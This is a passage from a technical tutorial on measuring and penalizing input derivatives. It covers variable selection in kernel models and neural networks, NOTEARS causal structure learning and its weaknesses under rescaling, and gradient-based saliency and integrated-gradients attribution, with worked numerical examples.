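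They also propose two variations on the penalty. One takes a single square root for a whole group of variables, so that the variables in the group enter or leave the model together. In the first experiment, where the relevant variables formed two groups of three, this reduced the selection error from 0.32 to 0.11. To use this variation, the analyst has to know the groups in advance.

The other variation penalizes the λ̂_j as well as their square roots, which helps when inputs are correlated. If x1 and x2 are identical and their slopes must add up to 1, the sum of the slopes is the same however they are split, so the original penalty may drop either variable. The sum of squared slopes is lowest when each slope is ½, so the combined penalty tends to keep both. This penalty reduced the selection error on the correlated pairs from 0.29 to 0.08. An engineer who wants the shortest sufficient list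 may still prefer to drop one of each pair.

The main obstacle to using these kernel methods on large data sets is the memory and computing time they need. For n examples and d variables, the algorithms use a matrix of second derivatives of the kernel with n·d rows and n·d columns. With 1,000 examples and 100 variables, this matrix has 10 billion entries and takes up 80 gigabytes in double precision. The algorithm of Gregorová and colleagues also takes longer to train than the older one.

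### Penalizing input gradients in neural networks

A neural network doesn't need this matrix, because a backward pass provides its slopes. But training requires the derivative of the penalty with respect to each weight, and the penalty already contains derivatives with respect to the inputs, so the computer has to differentiate a gradient. For the small network f(x) = v·tanh(w·x), the slope is v·w·(1 − tanh²(w·x)), and the computer has to differentiate this expression with respect to v and w.

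Software differentiates the penalty by running a second backward pass through the first. A gradient typically takes two or three times as much computation as the function itself, so adding the penalty multiplies the computation in each training step by about two or three, whatever the number of inputs. It also increases memory use.

ReLU units cause a further difficulty. The slope of v·max(0, w·x + c) is v·w where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere. Changing c can switch the unit off at a data point, which would remove the slope there. But the derivative of the slope with respect to c is zero, so gradient descent on the penalty doesn't change c and can only shrink v and w.

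Gregorová (2018), in *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities*, suggests replacing the derivatives with the differences in output between the original inputs and slightly perturbed ones, so that training needs only first derivatives. The form of the perturbation matters, because adding random noise to all the inputs during training is roughly equivalent to penalizing the sum of squared slopes, which makes the function smoother without dropping variables.

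Training in small batches also changes the penalty. To group slopes by variable, we have to average each variable's squared slopes over all the data before taking the square root. With one example per batch, the square root of the squared slope is its absolute value, so the penalty becomes a sum of absolute values, which doesn't group slopes by variable. Larger batches come closer to the intended penalty.

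In *The Neural LASSO* (2017), Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez add up the log probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and penalize the sum of the absolute values of that total's slopes at each training example. They chose absolute values so that the network's behaviour near each example would depend on few inputs, and a person could understand an individual prediction.

They measured this by counting, for each example, the inputs whose slope is at least a tenth of the largest one. The table gives the average count and the test accuracy. For the first four data sets, accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

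| Data | Number of inputs | Count without penalty | Count with penalty | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 49 | 8 | 2 | 0.943 | 0.994 |
| Income | 89 | 35 | 9 | 0.905 | 0.910 |
| Deaths from sepsis | 47 | 35 | 20 | 0.708 | 0.827 |
| Newsgroup posts | 5,000 | 4,167 | 35 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 1,472 | 1,432 | 80.9% | 79.3% |

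The penalty improved the predictions for sepsis, where the ordinary network had overfitted. On the newsgroup posts it cut the count by more than 99% but made the predictions much worse, and on the photographs it barely changed the count.

A low count doesn't mean that the network has dropped variables. In the synthetic data, the label in each of six regions is the sign of the product of two inputs, and the pair differs by region. A network can therefore depend on only two inputs near any given example and still need many more across the whole data set, including the ones that indicate the region. The scattered table of slopes above has a similar pattern. Ross and colleagues describe their networks as locally sparse but not globally sparse.

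### Inputs that annotators mark as irrelevant

The penalty of Ross and colleagues builds on an earlier one, for which an expert marks the inputs in each training example that should not affect the prediction, such as the background pixels of a photograph. The earlier penalty adds up the squared slopes for the marked inputs only.

The annotator has already chosen which slopes should be small, so the penalty doesn't need a square root to select them. But as with w², the penalty makes slopes small without making them exactly zero. It is most useful when different inputs are irrelevant in different examples. If a variable is irrelevant in every example, deleting it from the data is simpler and safer.

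### Penalizing first-layer weights

Another way to drop a variable from a network is to set its column of the first layer's weight matrix to zero, which removes all its connections to the first hidden layer. This drops the variable everywhere, even far from the data, and the proposition of Zheng and colleagues implies that it does not reduce the network's expressive power.

A penalty on the column also helps with networks like the earlier one, where two tanh(x1) units cancel but leave a nonzero column for an unused variable. Shrinking both weights to zero together lowers the penalty without changing the output.

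Zheng and colleagues penalize the sum of the absolute values of the first-layer weights. They write each weight as the difference of two nonnegative numbers and penalize the sum of those numbers, because the absolute value has a kink at zero, which standard optimizers handle badly. The resulting loss is smooth, and the optimizer can set both numbers to exactly zero because that is their lower bound.

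This penalty treats each weight separately, so it can zero most of a column but leave one connection through which the network still uses the variable. In the sepsis data, Ross and colleagues found that an absolute-value penalty on the network's weights tended to switch off whole hidden units instead of whole inputs. A penalty on the length of each column, the square root of its sum of squared weights, avoids this because it treats the column as a group, just as √λ̂_j treats the slopes of one variable as a group.

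The length of a column is a poor measure of how much the network uses the variable, because later layers can compensate for it. In a ReLU network, if we halve the weights and offsets of the first layer and double the weights of the second, the output stays the same but the first-layer penalty halves. Repeating this makes the penalty as small as we like without dropping any variable. The training loss therefore also has to limit the weights in the later layers. A derivative penalty doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on the function the network computes.

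### Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine selects variables without adding a derivative penalty to the loss. It fits a kernel model, computes the average gradient outer product M of the fitted function, and uses M to change the distance used in the next model. The entry of M in row j and column k is the average product of the partial derivatives with respect to x_j and x_k, and the diagonal entries are the λ̂_j.

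1. Start with an M that gives all variables equal weight.
2. Fit a kernel regression in which the squared distance between two points x and z is (x − z)ᵀ·M·(x − z).
3. Compute the input gradient of the fitted function at each training point.
4. Replace M with the average gradient outer product, and return to step 2.

If the function is nearly flat in a variable, the variable gets a small weight, and the next model treats points that differ only in that variable as nearly identical. This makes the next function even flatter in that variable.

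We can follow the process by hand if we keep only the diagonal of M and use a linear kernel with uncorrelated, standardized inputs. Kernel regression then penalizes each squared slope divided by the variable's current weight. If b is the slope that fits best, m is the current weight and τ is the strength of the penalty, the new slope is b·m/(m + τ), and its square is the next weight. With τ = 0.01 and a starting weight of 1:

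- A variable with b = 0.3 gets slopes of 0.297, 0.269 and 0.264 in the first three rounds, and settles at 0.262.
- A variable with b = 0.1 gets slopes of 0.099, 0.050, 0.020, 0.0037 and 0.00014 in the first five rounds, and tends to zero.

The threshold is b = 2√τ, or 0.2 here. The weaker variable's slope becomes negligible, though never exactly zero. The stronger variable loses only an eighth of its slope. The same feedback makes early mistakes hard to correct. If the first model misses a relevant variable, perhaps because it matters only in combination with another, the next model depends on it even less.

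Unlike the diagonal, the full matrix finds directions instead of individual variables. In the linear example, the first fit has slopes of 0.297 and 0.099. With the full matrix, every later fit can only scale both slopes by the same factor, so the second variable never drops out. The full matrix is useful for a function such as sin(x1 + x2), which uses both variables but varies in only one direction. To get a short list of variables, we need to use the diagonal.

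xRFM (Beaglehole et al., 2025) builds on this method. A single M can't represent a function that uses different variables in different regions. In the paper's example, the sign of x0 determines which three other variables matter. xRFM uses a tree to divide the data into regions and fits a separate recursive feature machine, with its own M, in each.

### Flat at the training points and steep between them

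All the derivative penalties above measure slopes at training points, so a function can avoid them by being flat at those points. Suppose the training data are y = x at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. The function

f(x) = x − sin(20πx)/(20π)

fits them perfectly, because the sine is zero at every multiple of 0.1. Its slope is 1 − cos(20πx), which is also zero at all of these points. The function climbs like a smooth staircase, with a flat spot at each training point and a slope of 2 halfway between neighbouring points. Its data-point estimate is exactly zero, so a method that relied on the estimate would conclude that it doesn't use x. Its true λ over the interval is 1.5, compared with 1 for the straight line y = x.

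Rosasco and colleagues include the smoothness term ν·‖f‖² to prevent this. The staircase bends sharply between every pair of points, which makes ‖f‖² large. They prove that if ‖f‖ stays below a fixed limit, the derivative penalty at the data points approaches the penalty over the whole distribution as the sample grows. The bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to one over the fourth root of the number of examples, the same slow rate as Wu and Li's bound for the slopes of deep networks.

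A small experiment shows the effect of the smoothness term. In it, y is x1² plus noise, and x2 is irrelevant and always close to zero. With 20 training examples and no smoothness term (ν = 0), the method selected both variables, because neither the error nor the derivative penalty limits what the function does away from x2 = 0. With ν = 10, it selected only x1. Both learned functions predicted accurately where there were data. In a second experiment with 20 inputs, selection was poor when ν was 0.5 but changed little once ν was 1 or more.

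Neural networks have no ‖f‖² to penalize. Limiting the size of the weights in all layers, as Wu and Li do, serves a similar purpose when the activation function is smooth. Training can also apply the derivative penalty at new points in each round, such as slightly shifted copies of the inputs, so that the function can't satisfy the penalty by being flat only around a fixed set of points. Neither method guarantees that the slope is zero between the points.

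To remove variables completely, an analyst can use the derivative penalty to choose them, then delete their columns from the data and retrain the network. The new network can't depend on the deleted columns at any input, and the change in error on held-out data shows how much removing them reduced accuracy.

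## Can derivatives show which variables drive which others?

Structure learning treats each variable in turn as the output, whereas the examples so far had one chosen output. With d variables, the computer fits d functions, where f_j predicts x_j from the others, and draws an arrow from x_k to x_j if f_j depends on x_k. For example, if rainfall affects soil moisture and soil moisture affects crop yield, the graph has an arrow from rainfall to moisture and another from moisture to yield. It has no arrow from rainfall to yield if rainfall affects yield only through moisture.

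The graph must have no cycles, so following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it. This makes the problem hard because the computer can't choose each variable's predictors separately. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without cycles, so many older methods change one arrow at a time and keep the changes that improve the fit. Zheng and colleagues use derivatives to replace this search with ordinary numerical optimization, which adjusts all the arrows at once.

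### A matrix of derivatives

The method collects the slopes of all d functions in a matrix W with the entries

W_kj = √E[(∂f_j/∂x_k)²]

Entry (k, j) of the matrix W is the square root of the average squared derivative of the function for x_j with respect to x_k. Suppose that x1 is uniform between −1 and 1 and x2 = x1² + noise. The function for x2 is x1², so W_12 = √(4/3), or about 1.15. If the function for x1 does not depend on x2, W_21 is 0. The graph has an arrow wherever W has a nonzero entry, if the functions and data meet the conditions under which a zero average squared derivative implies that the function does not depend on that variable.

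### Measuring cycles

To rule out cycles, the method requires the following function to be zero:

h(W) = tr exp(W∘W) − d

Here W∘W is W with every entry squared, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If A = W∘W, then the matrix exponential exp(A) is I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, where I is the identity matrix. The diagonal entries of A² sum the products of squared weights along every two-step route from a variable back to itself, those of A³ do the same for three-step routes, and so on. None of these products is negative, so they can't cancel. If the graph has no cycles, they are all zero and only I contributes to the trace. The trace of I is d, so h = 0.

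Suppose that two variables each predict the other with weight 1. Then A has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, and A² = I. Every even power of A has trace 2 and every odd power has trace 0, so

h = 2·(1 + 1/2 + 1/24 + 1/720 + …) − 2 ≈ 1.09

With weights a and b, h is 2·cosh(ab) − 2, which is 0 when either weight is 0. If a = 1 and b = 0.1, h is only about 0.01. h is also positive when a variable predicts itself, which prevents f_j from simply copying x_j.

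### Training with the constraint

Training minimizes the total prediction error of the d functions plus a sparsity penalty, subject to h(W) = 0. The optimizer adds multiples of h and h² to the loss and increases their coefficients over successive rounds until h is almost zero.

*On the Convergence of Continuous Constrained Optimization for Structure Learning* (Ng, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2022) proves that the gradient of h is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. In the two-variable example with a = 1, h is close to b² for small b, so it is almost flat near b = 0 and barely pushes b toward 0. The multiples therefore have to keep growing, and in practice training stops when h is around 10⁻⁸, which leaves b at about 0.0001. The software then deletes all entries below a cutoff, often 0.3, so the final arrows depend partly on the cutoff.

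For neural networks, Zheng and colleagues use weights instead of derivatives. Their method, NOTEARS-MLP, sets W_kj to the length of the column of weights that connects x_k to the first layer of the network for x_j. A network that ignores x_k can always be rewritten so that this column is zero, and column lengths take less compute than derivatives, which require a backward pass at every data point.

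If a column of first-layer weights is zero, the corresponding derivative is also zero, so if the graph defined by the column lengths has no cycles, neither does the graph defined by the derivatives. But a cutoff on column lengths can delete an arrow even when the derivative is large, because later layers can amplify a small first-layer weight. Computing the average squared derivatives of the fitted networks before applying the cutoff would reveal such cases.

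### Results on simulated and protein data

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on random graphs with 10, 20 or 40 variables and 200 or 1,000 samples. The graphs had one, two or four times as many arrows as variables. They generated the data with four kinds of nonlinear functions and repeated each setting ten times. Each network had one hidden layer of ten sigmoid units. They scored each learned graph by counting the arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse to correct it.

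NOTEARS-MLP made the fewest errors in many settings, especially when neural networks had generated the data. A kernel method and CAM did better on random smooth functions drawn from a Gaussian process. CAM searches for an ordering of the variables and fits sums of one-variable curves. With 40 variables and 1,000 samples, the kernel method took more than 90 minutes, while NOTEARS-MLP took less than five.

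Arrows were harder to recover from small samples and in dense graphs. On data generated by neural networks, with 40 variables, 160 true arrows and 200 samples, NOTEARS-MLP found 57% of the true arrows, and 18% of the arrows it predicted were wrong. These figures are for a cutoff of 0.5, which improved the results in this setting.

NOTEARS-MLP was also tested on 7,466 measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in human immune cells, for which biologists have an accepted network. It predicted 13 arrows. Seven agreed with the accepted network, three were reversed, and three joined pairs that the network doesn't connect directly. The total error, which counts extra, reversed and missing arrows, was 16. This implies that the method missed ten connections entirely and that the accepted network has 20 arrows, so a graph with no arrows would have an error of 20. NOTEARS, the earlier linear version,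 had an error of 22.

NOTEARS-MLP correctly connected ten pairs of variables, and seven of those arrows pointed the right way. Tossing a coin for each direction would do at least this well about 17% of the time, so this is little evidence that the method can find directions.

### A used predictor need not be a cause

Suppose X is normal with variance 1, and Y is X plus independent normal noise with variance 1. Predicting Y from X gives a slope of 1. Predicting X from Y gives a slope of ½, with an error that is independent of Y. Both models describe the same distribution, so no amount of data on X and Y can show which variable drives the other. The derivatives are nonzero in both directions, and the method has to drop one of them because it doesn't allow cycles.

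An analyst can identify the direction by assuming more about the data. The usual assumptions are that each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, and that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. If a hidden variable drives both X and Y, each may help predict the other even though neither causes the other. Under these assumptions, if the functions are nonlinear, only the true direction leaves errors that are independent of the predictor, except in some special cases. The direction can also be identified if the functions are linear and the noise isn't normally distributed.

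Even when the data determine which variable drives the other, a method must use the right information to find the direction. NOTEARS-MLP, for example, normally minimizes squared error, and it does not test whether the errors are independent of the predictors.

### Changing the units can reverse an arrow

In the example above, let X be a length in centimetres. With an arrow from X to Y, the total error is 2, which is the variance of X (1) plus the variance of the noise in Y (1). With the arrow reversed, the total is 2.5, which is the variance of Y (2) plus the error in predicting X from Y (½). Least squares selects the graph with the lower total, so it correctly gives the arrow from X to Y.

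Measuring X in millimetres instead multiplies its variance by 100. The total error is then 101 for the arrow from X to Y and 52 for the reverse, so minimizing squared error gives the wrong direction. If we standardize both variables, the two totals are equal. Curved relationships have the same problem. If Y helps to predict X at all, a large enough change in the units of X gives the arrow from Y to X the lower total error.

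Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, showed this with four variables and 1,000 samples. On the original data, linear NOTEARS came close to the true graph. After standardization, it reversed an arrow, while a method designed not to depend on units found the correct graph both times. Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, showed that someone can control which graph NOTEARS returns by rescaling the variables, even if they can rescale only some of them.

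This weakness can look like a strength in simulations. A simulated variable inherits variation from its causes and adds noise, so variance tends to grow from causes to effects. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) measure the strength of this pattern with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance puts every cause before its effects, and ½ is the chance level.

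On data simulated the way Zheng and colleagues did, average varsortability was between 0.87 and 0.98, depending on the type of graph. Reisach and colleagues tried a crude method that sorts the variables by variance and draws an arrow from each variable to all the later ones. They counted the pairs of variables for which the resulting graph gave a wrong answer about the effect of an intervention. On the sparser of their two kinds of purely random graph, sorting by variance produced an average of 7.7 errors, compared with 27.9 for a random order.

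Real data may not follow this pattern. In the protein data, varsortability was 0.57. Even variables measured in the same units may not follow it. As Reisach and colleagues point out, a darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from the target, but the dart's distance from the target can vary less than the player's distance from the board.

### Replies to the objection

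Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, argue that varsortability doesn't explain the performance of these methods. In their three-variable example, varsortability is 1, but a graph with one arrow reversed has a lower total least-squares error than the true graph (about 1.92 versus 2).

They offer another explanation for the poor results on standardized data. For linear functions, least squares provably finds the true graph if the noise variances are equal or nearly equal. Standardizing divides each noise variance by the total variance of its variable, which can make the noise variances very unequal. In simulated graphs with 50 variables and an average degree of 4, the largest noise variance was about 2,079 times the smallest after standardization. Based on the theory, we would therefore expect failure on such data.

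This corrects the explanation, but the practical objection remains because an analyst with real data rarely knows which units would make the noise variances equal, if such units exist.

We can remove the dependence on units by adding up the logarithms of the error variances instead of the variances themselves. Changing the units of X then adds the same amount to the score of every graph. In the example with X and Y, the two directions always tie, which is correct because the data can't distinguish them.

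But this loss is harder to minimize. Ng and colleagues tested a linear method that uses it on graphs with 50 variables and 50 arrows, with a million samples and a varsortability of 0.97. They counted only errors that the data could in principle reveal. The method averaged about 120 errors, whereas an empty graph would have had 50 and a method based on independence tests made fewer than two. Ng and colleagues suspect that the optimizer gets stuck in poor local minima.

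### When the assumptions fail

*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 algorithms under eight violations of their assumptions, with more than 70,000 runs on over 2,400 simulated data sets. The table shows average errors on graphs with 10 variables and 20 arrows, using 2,000 samples. An empty graph would score 20. The nonlinear data came from Gaussian processes.

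| Condition | NOTEARS, linear data | NOTEARS-MLP, nonlinear data | CAM, nonlinear data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 1.5 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
| Hidden common causes | 8.5 | 17.0 | 10.4 |
| Measurement error | 12.5 | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| Samples that depend on earlier ones | 12.2 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| Noise that differs between two groups | 5.5 | 16.4 | 13.8 |
| Effects that cancel out | 2.7 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
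| Missing values | 2.3 | 12.3 | 6.5 |
| Standardized variables | 18.0 | 16.1 | 4.7 |
| Linear and nonlinear data swapped | 19.0 | 5.9 | 17.8 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind are robust to every violation of their assumptions except a change of scale. By "robust" they mean that the methods perform well compared with the alternatives, though their errors can still be large. With hidden common causes, for example, NOTEARS-MLP did only slightly better than an empty graph. Its best score, 5.9, was on linear data, which hardly violate its assumptions because a neural network can represent linear functions.

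Standardizing the data raised linear NOTEARS's error from 1.5 to 18.0. NOTEARS-MLP's error rose only from 12.4 to 16.1, but it was already high before standardization. CAM's error didn't change. On data generated by neural networks, NOTEARS-MLP beat CAM under most violations, but after standardization its error was 18.2, compared with 12.4 for CAM.

These scores are also better than a user could expect, because Yi and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on each data set, which requires knowing the true graph.

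### Finding the pair but not the direction

Suhr, Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability–Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery*, tested these methods on standardized nonlinear data with 2,500 samples. With 25 variables, 85% of NOTEARS-MLP's predicted arrows joined the right pair of variables, and 70% also pointed the right way. With 200 variables, the figures were 86% and 60%, and training took about 16 hours.

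The data did contain information about direction. Suhr and colleagues' method scores graphs by the logarithm of the error variance and fits new curves for each set of predictors it considers. With 200 variables, it took about seven seconds, and 99% of its predicted arrows were correct, including their direction. It found 64% of the true arrows, compared with 43% for NOTEARS-MLP.

In a separate test, Suhr and colleagues stopped training at various points and used the functions learned so far to score the true graph and 1,000 graphs based on random orderings. None of the three derivative-based or related continuous methods reliably ranked the true graph first, but a simpler method that fitted new curves for each graph did. Suhr and colleagues suggest that the networks adapt to whichever graph training currently favours, which makes better graphs score worse.

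An analyst who already knows some of the directions, perhaps from an experiment, can build them into the training by forcing chosen entries of W to be zero or nonzero. *Evaluation of Induced Expert Knowledge in Causal Structure Learning by NOTEARS* (Chowdhury, Rashid and Terejanu, 2023) tested this in simulations with 160 random graphs. Constraints that corrected the method's mistakes improved the results, and knowing that an arrow exists helped more than knowing that one doesn't.

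## How do saliency and attribution methods relate to the average squared derivative?

The average squared derivative gives each variable one number for a whole data set. A saliency map scores the inputs of a single example, such as the pixels of one photograph, to show which affect the model's output. The most common gradient-based scores use the same partial derivatives as λ_j, but differ in where they evaluate the derivatives and whether they keep the signs.

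We can compare them on the function

f(x1, x2, x3) = x1²·x2

which ignores x3. Its input gradient is (2·x1·x2, x1², 0). If the inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, then λ_1 = 4/9, λ_2 = 1/5 and λ_3 = 0. The example to explain is the point (0.5, 1, 0.8), where the output is 0.25.

### Plain saliency

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, score each input by the absolute value of its partial derivative:

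saliency_j(x) = |∂f/∂x_j| at x

In the example, the scores are 1, 0.25 and 0. The idea comes from linear models, where the size of a weight shows how strongly an input affects the output. A deep network is roughly linear near any one image, so its slopes there can be used like weights. For an image classifier, f is the logit of one class, and a single backward pass gives every pixel's score.

Squaring a saliency score removes the absolute value, so

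(1/n)·Σ_i saliency_j(x_i)² = λ̂_j

Squaring the maps and then averaging them over a data set therefore gives exactly the data-point estimate. The squaring must come first because signed slopes can cancel. Averaging the signed gradients of the example function over all inputs gives 0 for x1, 1/3 for x2 and 0 for x3, so x1 scores the same as the unused x3.

A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep only the largest of the three absolute derivatives. The average of the squared maps at each pixel is therefore at least the largest of the three λ̂ values and at most their sum, so it is zero only if all three are zero. They also draw each map for the class with the highest logit. Averaging the squared derivatives of that logit gives λ̂ for the function that returns the highest logit, and this λ̂ is zero for any input that affects only the lower-ranked classes.

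Averaging also makes more sense for tables than for photographs. A table column holds the same variable in every row, such as age, but the same pixel may show an eye in one photograph and the sky in another.

### Gradient times input

This score multiplies the partial derivative by the value of the input:

x_j · ∂f/∂x_j

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if we set the input to zero. In the example, the scores are 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The estimate is exact for x2, because f is linear in x2. For x1, it is twice the true change of 0.25.

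Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a score that depends on where zero lies on the input's scale. Suppose a forecast of electricity demand rises by 2 units per degree Celsius. When the temperature is 20 °C, its score is 40. In kelvins the slope is still 2, but the temperature is 293.15, so the score is 586.3. At 0 °C, the Celsius score is zero however steep the function is. For the same reason, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues point out in *SmoothGrad* (2017), a map of these scores can never highlight a black ball on a white background if the software encodes black as 0.

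Changing the size of the units doesn't affect the product of input and slope, because it multiplies the input and divides the slope by the same factor. In contrast, λ_j is 4 for both temperature scales but depends on the size of the units.

### SmoothGrad

Plain saliency maps of photographs look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues found that a pixel's slope can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

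SmoothGrad_j(x) = E[∂f/∂x_j at x + ε]

Here ε is normal noise with standard deviation σ. They found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the input range worked well, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little further difference. With σ = 0.2, which is 10% of the range, the scores for the example are 1, 0.29 and 0. The score for x2 rises from 0.25 to 0.29 because the average of (0.5 + ε)² is 0.25 plus the noise variance, 0.04.

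In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) show that SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of a blurred function, whose value at x is the average of f(x + ε) over random noise ε. This holds because differentiating the average gives the same result as averaging the derivatives. The identity fails if we average the absolute values of the derivatives instead. It also fails for step functions. Blurring a step produces a smooth rising curve, but SmoothGrad for the step is zero everywhere because the step is flat on both sides of the jump.

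The noise can also reveal dependence where there are no data. The small network from the two-interval example rises from −1 to 1 only in the gap between x = −1 and x = 1, which contains no data. At x = 1.5, plain saliency is 0. With σ = 0.4, about 11% of the noisy copies land in the gap, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad is about 0.11.

SmoothGrad averages gradients with their signs, so positive and negative slopes can cancel. The variant SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, which makes it the average squared derivative for a normal distribution centred on the example. It equals the square of SmoothGrad plus the variance of the slope across the noisy copies, known as VarGrad. For x2 in the example, this is 0.29² + 0.043 = 0.127.

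Normal noise has positive density everywhere. So if SmoothGrad-Squared were exactly zero for a variable at even one example, the earlier proof would show that a continuous function with limited steepness ignores that variable on the whole space. But a finite number of noisy copies can't show that the value is exactly zero, and few of them land far from the example.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, wanted a score that still works when a network is nearly flat at the example itself. Their method, integrated gradients, compares the example x with a baseline x′, such as an entirely black image. It averages the slope along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies the result by the distance that the input travels:

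IG_j(x) = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x_j at x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Suppose the baseline in the example is (0, 0, 0). The line then consists of the points (0.5α, α, 0.8α), with α from 0 to 1.

1. The slope in x1 is 2·0.5α·α = α², which averages 1/3. The input travels 0.5, so x1 scores 1/6, or 0.167.
2. The slope in x2 is 0.25·α², which averages 1/12. The input travels 1, so x2 scores 0.083.
3. The slope in x3 is always 0, so x3 scores 0.

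Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps. The result is gradient times input if the baseline is zero and the only step is at the example itself.

Integrated gradients gives the same scores when we change an input's units or zero point, provided that we convert the baseline too. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property as affine scale invariance. In the electricity example, with a baseline of 15 °C, a temperature of 20 °C scores 10 whether we measure in Celsius or kelvins.

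### The Cauchy–Schwarz bound

Let g(α) be the slope in x_j at each point of the path. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares:

(∫₀¹ g(α) dα)² ≤ ∫₀¹ g(α)² dα

Multiplying both sides by the squared distance gives

IG_j(x)² ≤ (x_j − x′_j)² · ∫₀¹ g(α)² dα

The integral on the right is the average squared derivative along the path. If it is zero, the integrated-gradients score is zero too. For x1 in the example, the left side is 1/36, or about 0.028, and the right side is 0.25·(1/5) = 0.05. The right side exceeds the left by the variance of the slope along the path times the squared distance, so the two sides are equal if the slope is constant.

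A variable can score 0 at a particular input even when the function depends on it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Because x1 is the smaller variable along the whole path from the baseline to the input, integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. But the function does depend on x2, and λ_2 is ½ if both variables are uniform between 0 and 3.

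The bound uses the average squared derivative along the path, which may differ greatly from the average over the data. In the example with a gap, λ is zero over the data. But if the baseline is −1.5 and the input is 1.5, the path crosses the gap and integrated gradients gives x a score of 2. The average squared derivative along this path is 2/3 and the squared distance is 9, so the bound on the squared score is 6, while the actual squared score is 4.

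The scores also recover the total effect T_j if the inputs are independent and we make each example's baseline by redrawing x_j at random and keeping the other inputs. Only x_j then differs between the example and its baseline, so the score for x_j is the whole change in the output. Half the average of the squared scores therefore equals T_j.

If a variable's score is zero for every input in a box, the function doesn't depend on that variable there. As the input moves along a straight line from a fixed baseline in the box, the score is proportional to the slope accumulated so far. If this total stays at zero, the slope must be zero all along the line, and almost every point in the box lies on such a line. A zero score for one example proves little, and checking only the examples in a data set doesn't cover every input in the box.

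### The scores side by side

The second column of the table gives the scores of x1, x2 and x3 for the example, or over the whole distribution if the method averages over it. In the next two columns, "unused" means that the function does not depend on the variable anywhere in the input space.

| Method | Scores | Does an unused variable always score zero? | Does a zero score show that the variable is unused? | Local or global? | Baseline needed? |
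|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain saliency | 1, 0.25, 0 | Yes | No | Local | No |
| Gradient times input | 0.5, 0.25, 0 | Yes | No | Local | Zero is the implicit baseline |
| SmoothGrad | 1, 0.29, 0 | Yes | No | Local, with a neighbourhood | No |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 1.206, 0.127, 0 | Yes | Only if exact, for a continuous function of limited steepness | Local, with a neighbourhood | No |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.167, 0.083, 0 | Yes | No | Local, with a path | Yes |
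| Average signed gradient | 0, 0.333, 0 | Yes | No | Global | No |
| Average squared derivative | 0.444, 0.2, 0 | Yes | Under the earlier conditions on the function, domain and distribution | Global | No |

All of these methods give unused variables a score of zero because they use true derivatives. Guided backpropagation, another way to draw saliency maps, can give an unused variable a nonzero score because it discards negative values at each ReLU unit during the backward pass. For example, the network max(0, x) − max(0, x) always returns 0. At x = 1, its two units contribute slopes of 1 and −1, which cancel, but guided backpropagation discards the −1 and gives x a score of 1.

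### Completeness

An attribution method satisfies the completeness axiom if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the example and the output for the baseline:

Σ_j score_j = f(x) − f(x′)

Integrated gradients scores add up to the total change in the output for any function whose changes we can recover by integrating its slopes along the path. By the chain rule, the rate at which the output changes along the path is the sum over j of (x_j − x′_j) times the slope in x_j. Integrating both sides shows that the total change equals the sum of the scores. In the example, the scores add up to 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4. Gradient times input adds up to 0.75, three times the actual change, because doubling all the inputs multiplies the output by eight.

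Completeness gives the scores the same unit as the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums, where each score would be an amount of money. Completeness also provides a check on the numerical integration, for which they suggest that 20 to 300 steps are enough. In the example, using the right-hand end of each step, the scores add up to 0.269 with 20 steps and 0.251 with 300.

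The completeness axiom doesn't determine how to divide the total. With the baseline (0.5, 0, 0), the scores in the example are 0, 0.25 and 0, which also add up to 0.25. x1 scores zero because it has the same value in the example and the baseline. A rule that split every change equally among the inputs would also be complete, but would give a third of the change to the unused x3. A separate axiom, called dummy or Sensitivity(b), requires unused variables to score zero.

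Adding more axioms narrows the choice of method but still leaves more than one. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that integrate along a single path, only the straight line used by integrated gradients always treats interchangeable inputs equally. But they note that Shapley values, which average over many paths, satisfy the same axioms. For min(x1, x2) with the input (1, 3), Shapley values attribute ½ to each input, whereas integrated gradients attributes the full 1 to x1. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

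The average squared derivatives are not complete, and nobody needs them to be. Each λ_j answers a separate question about one variable.

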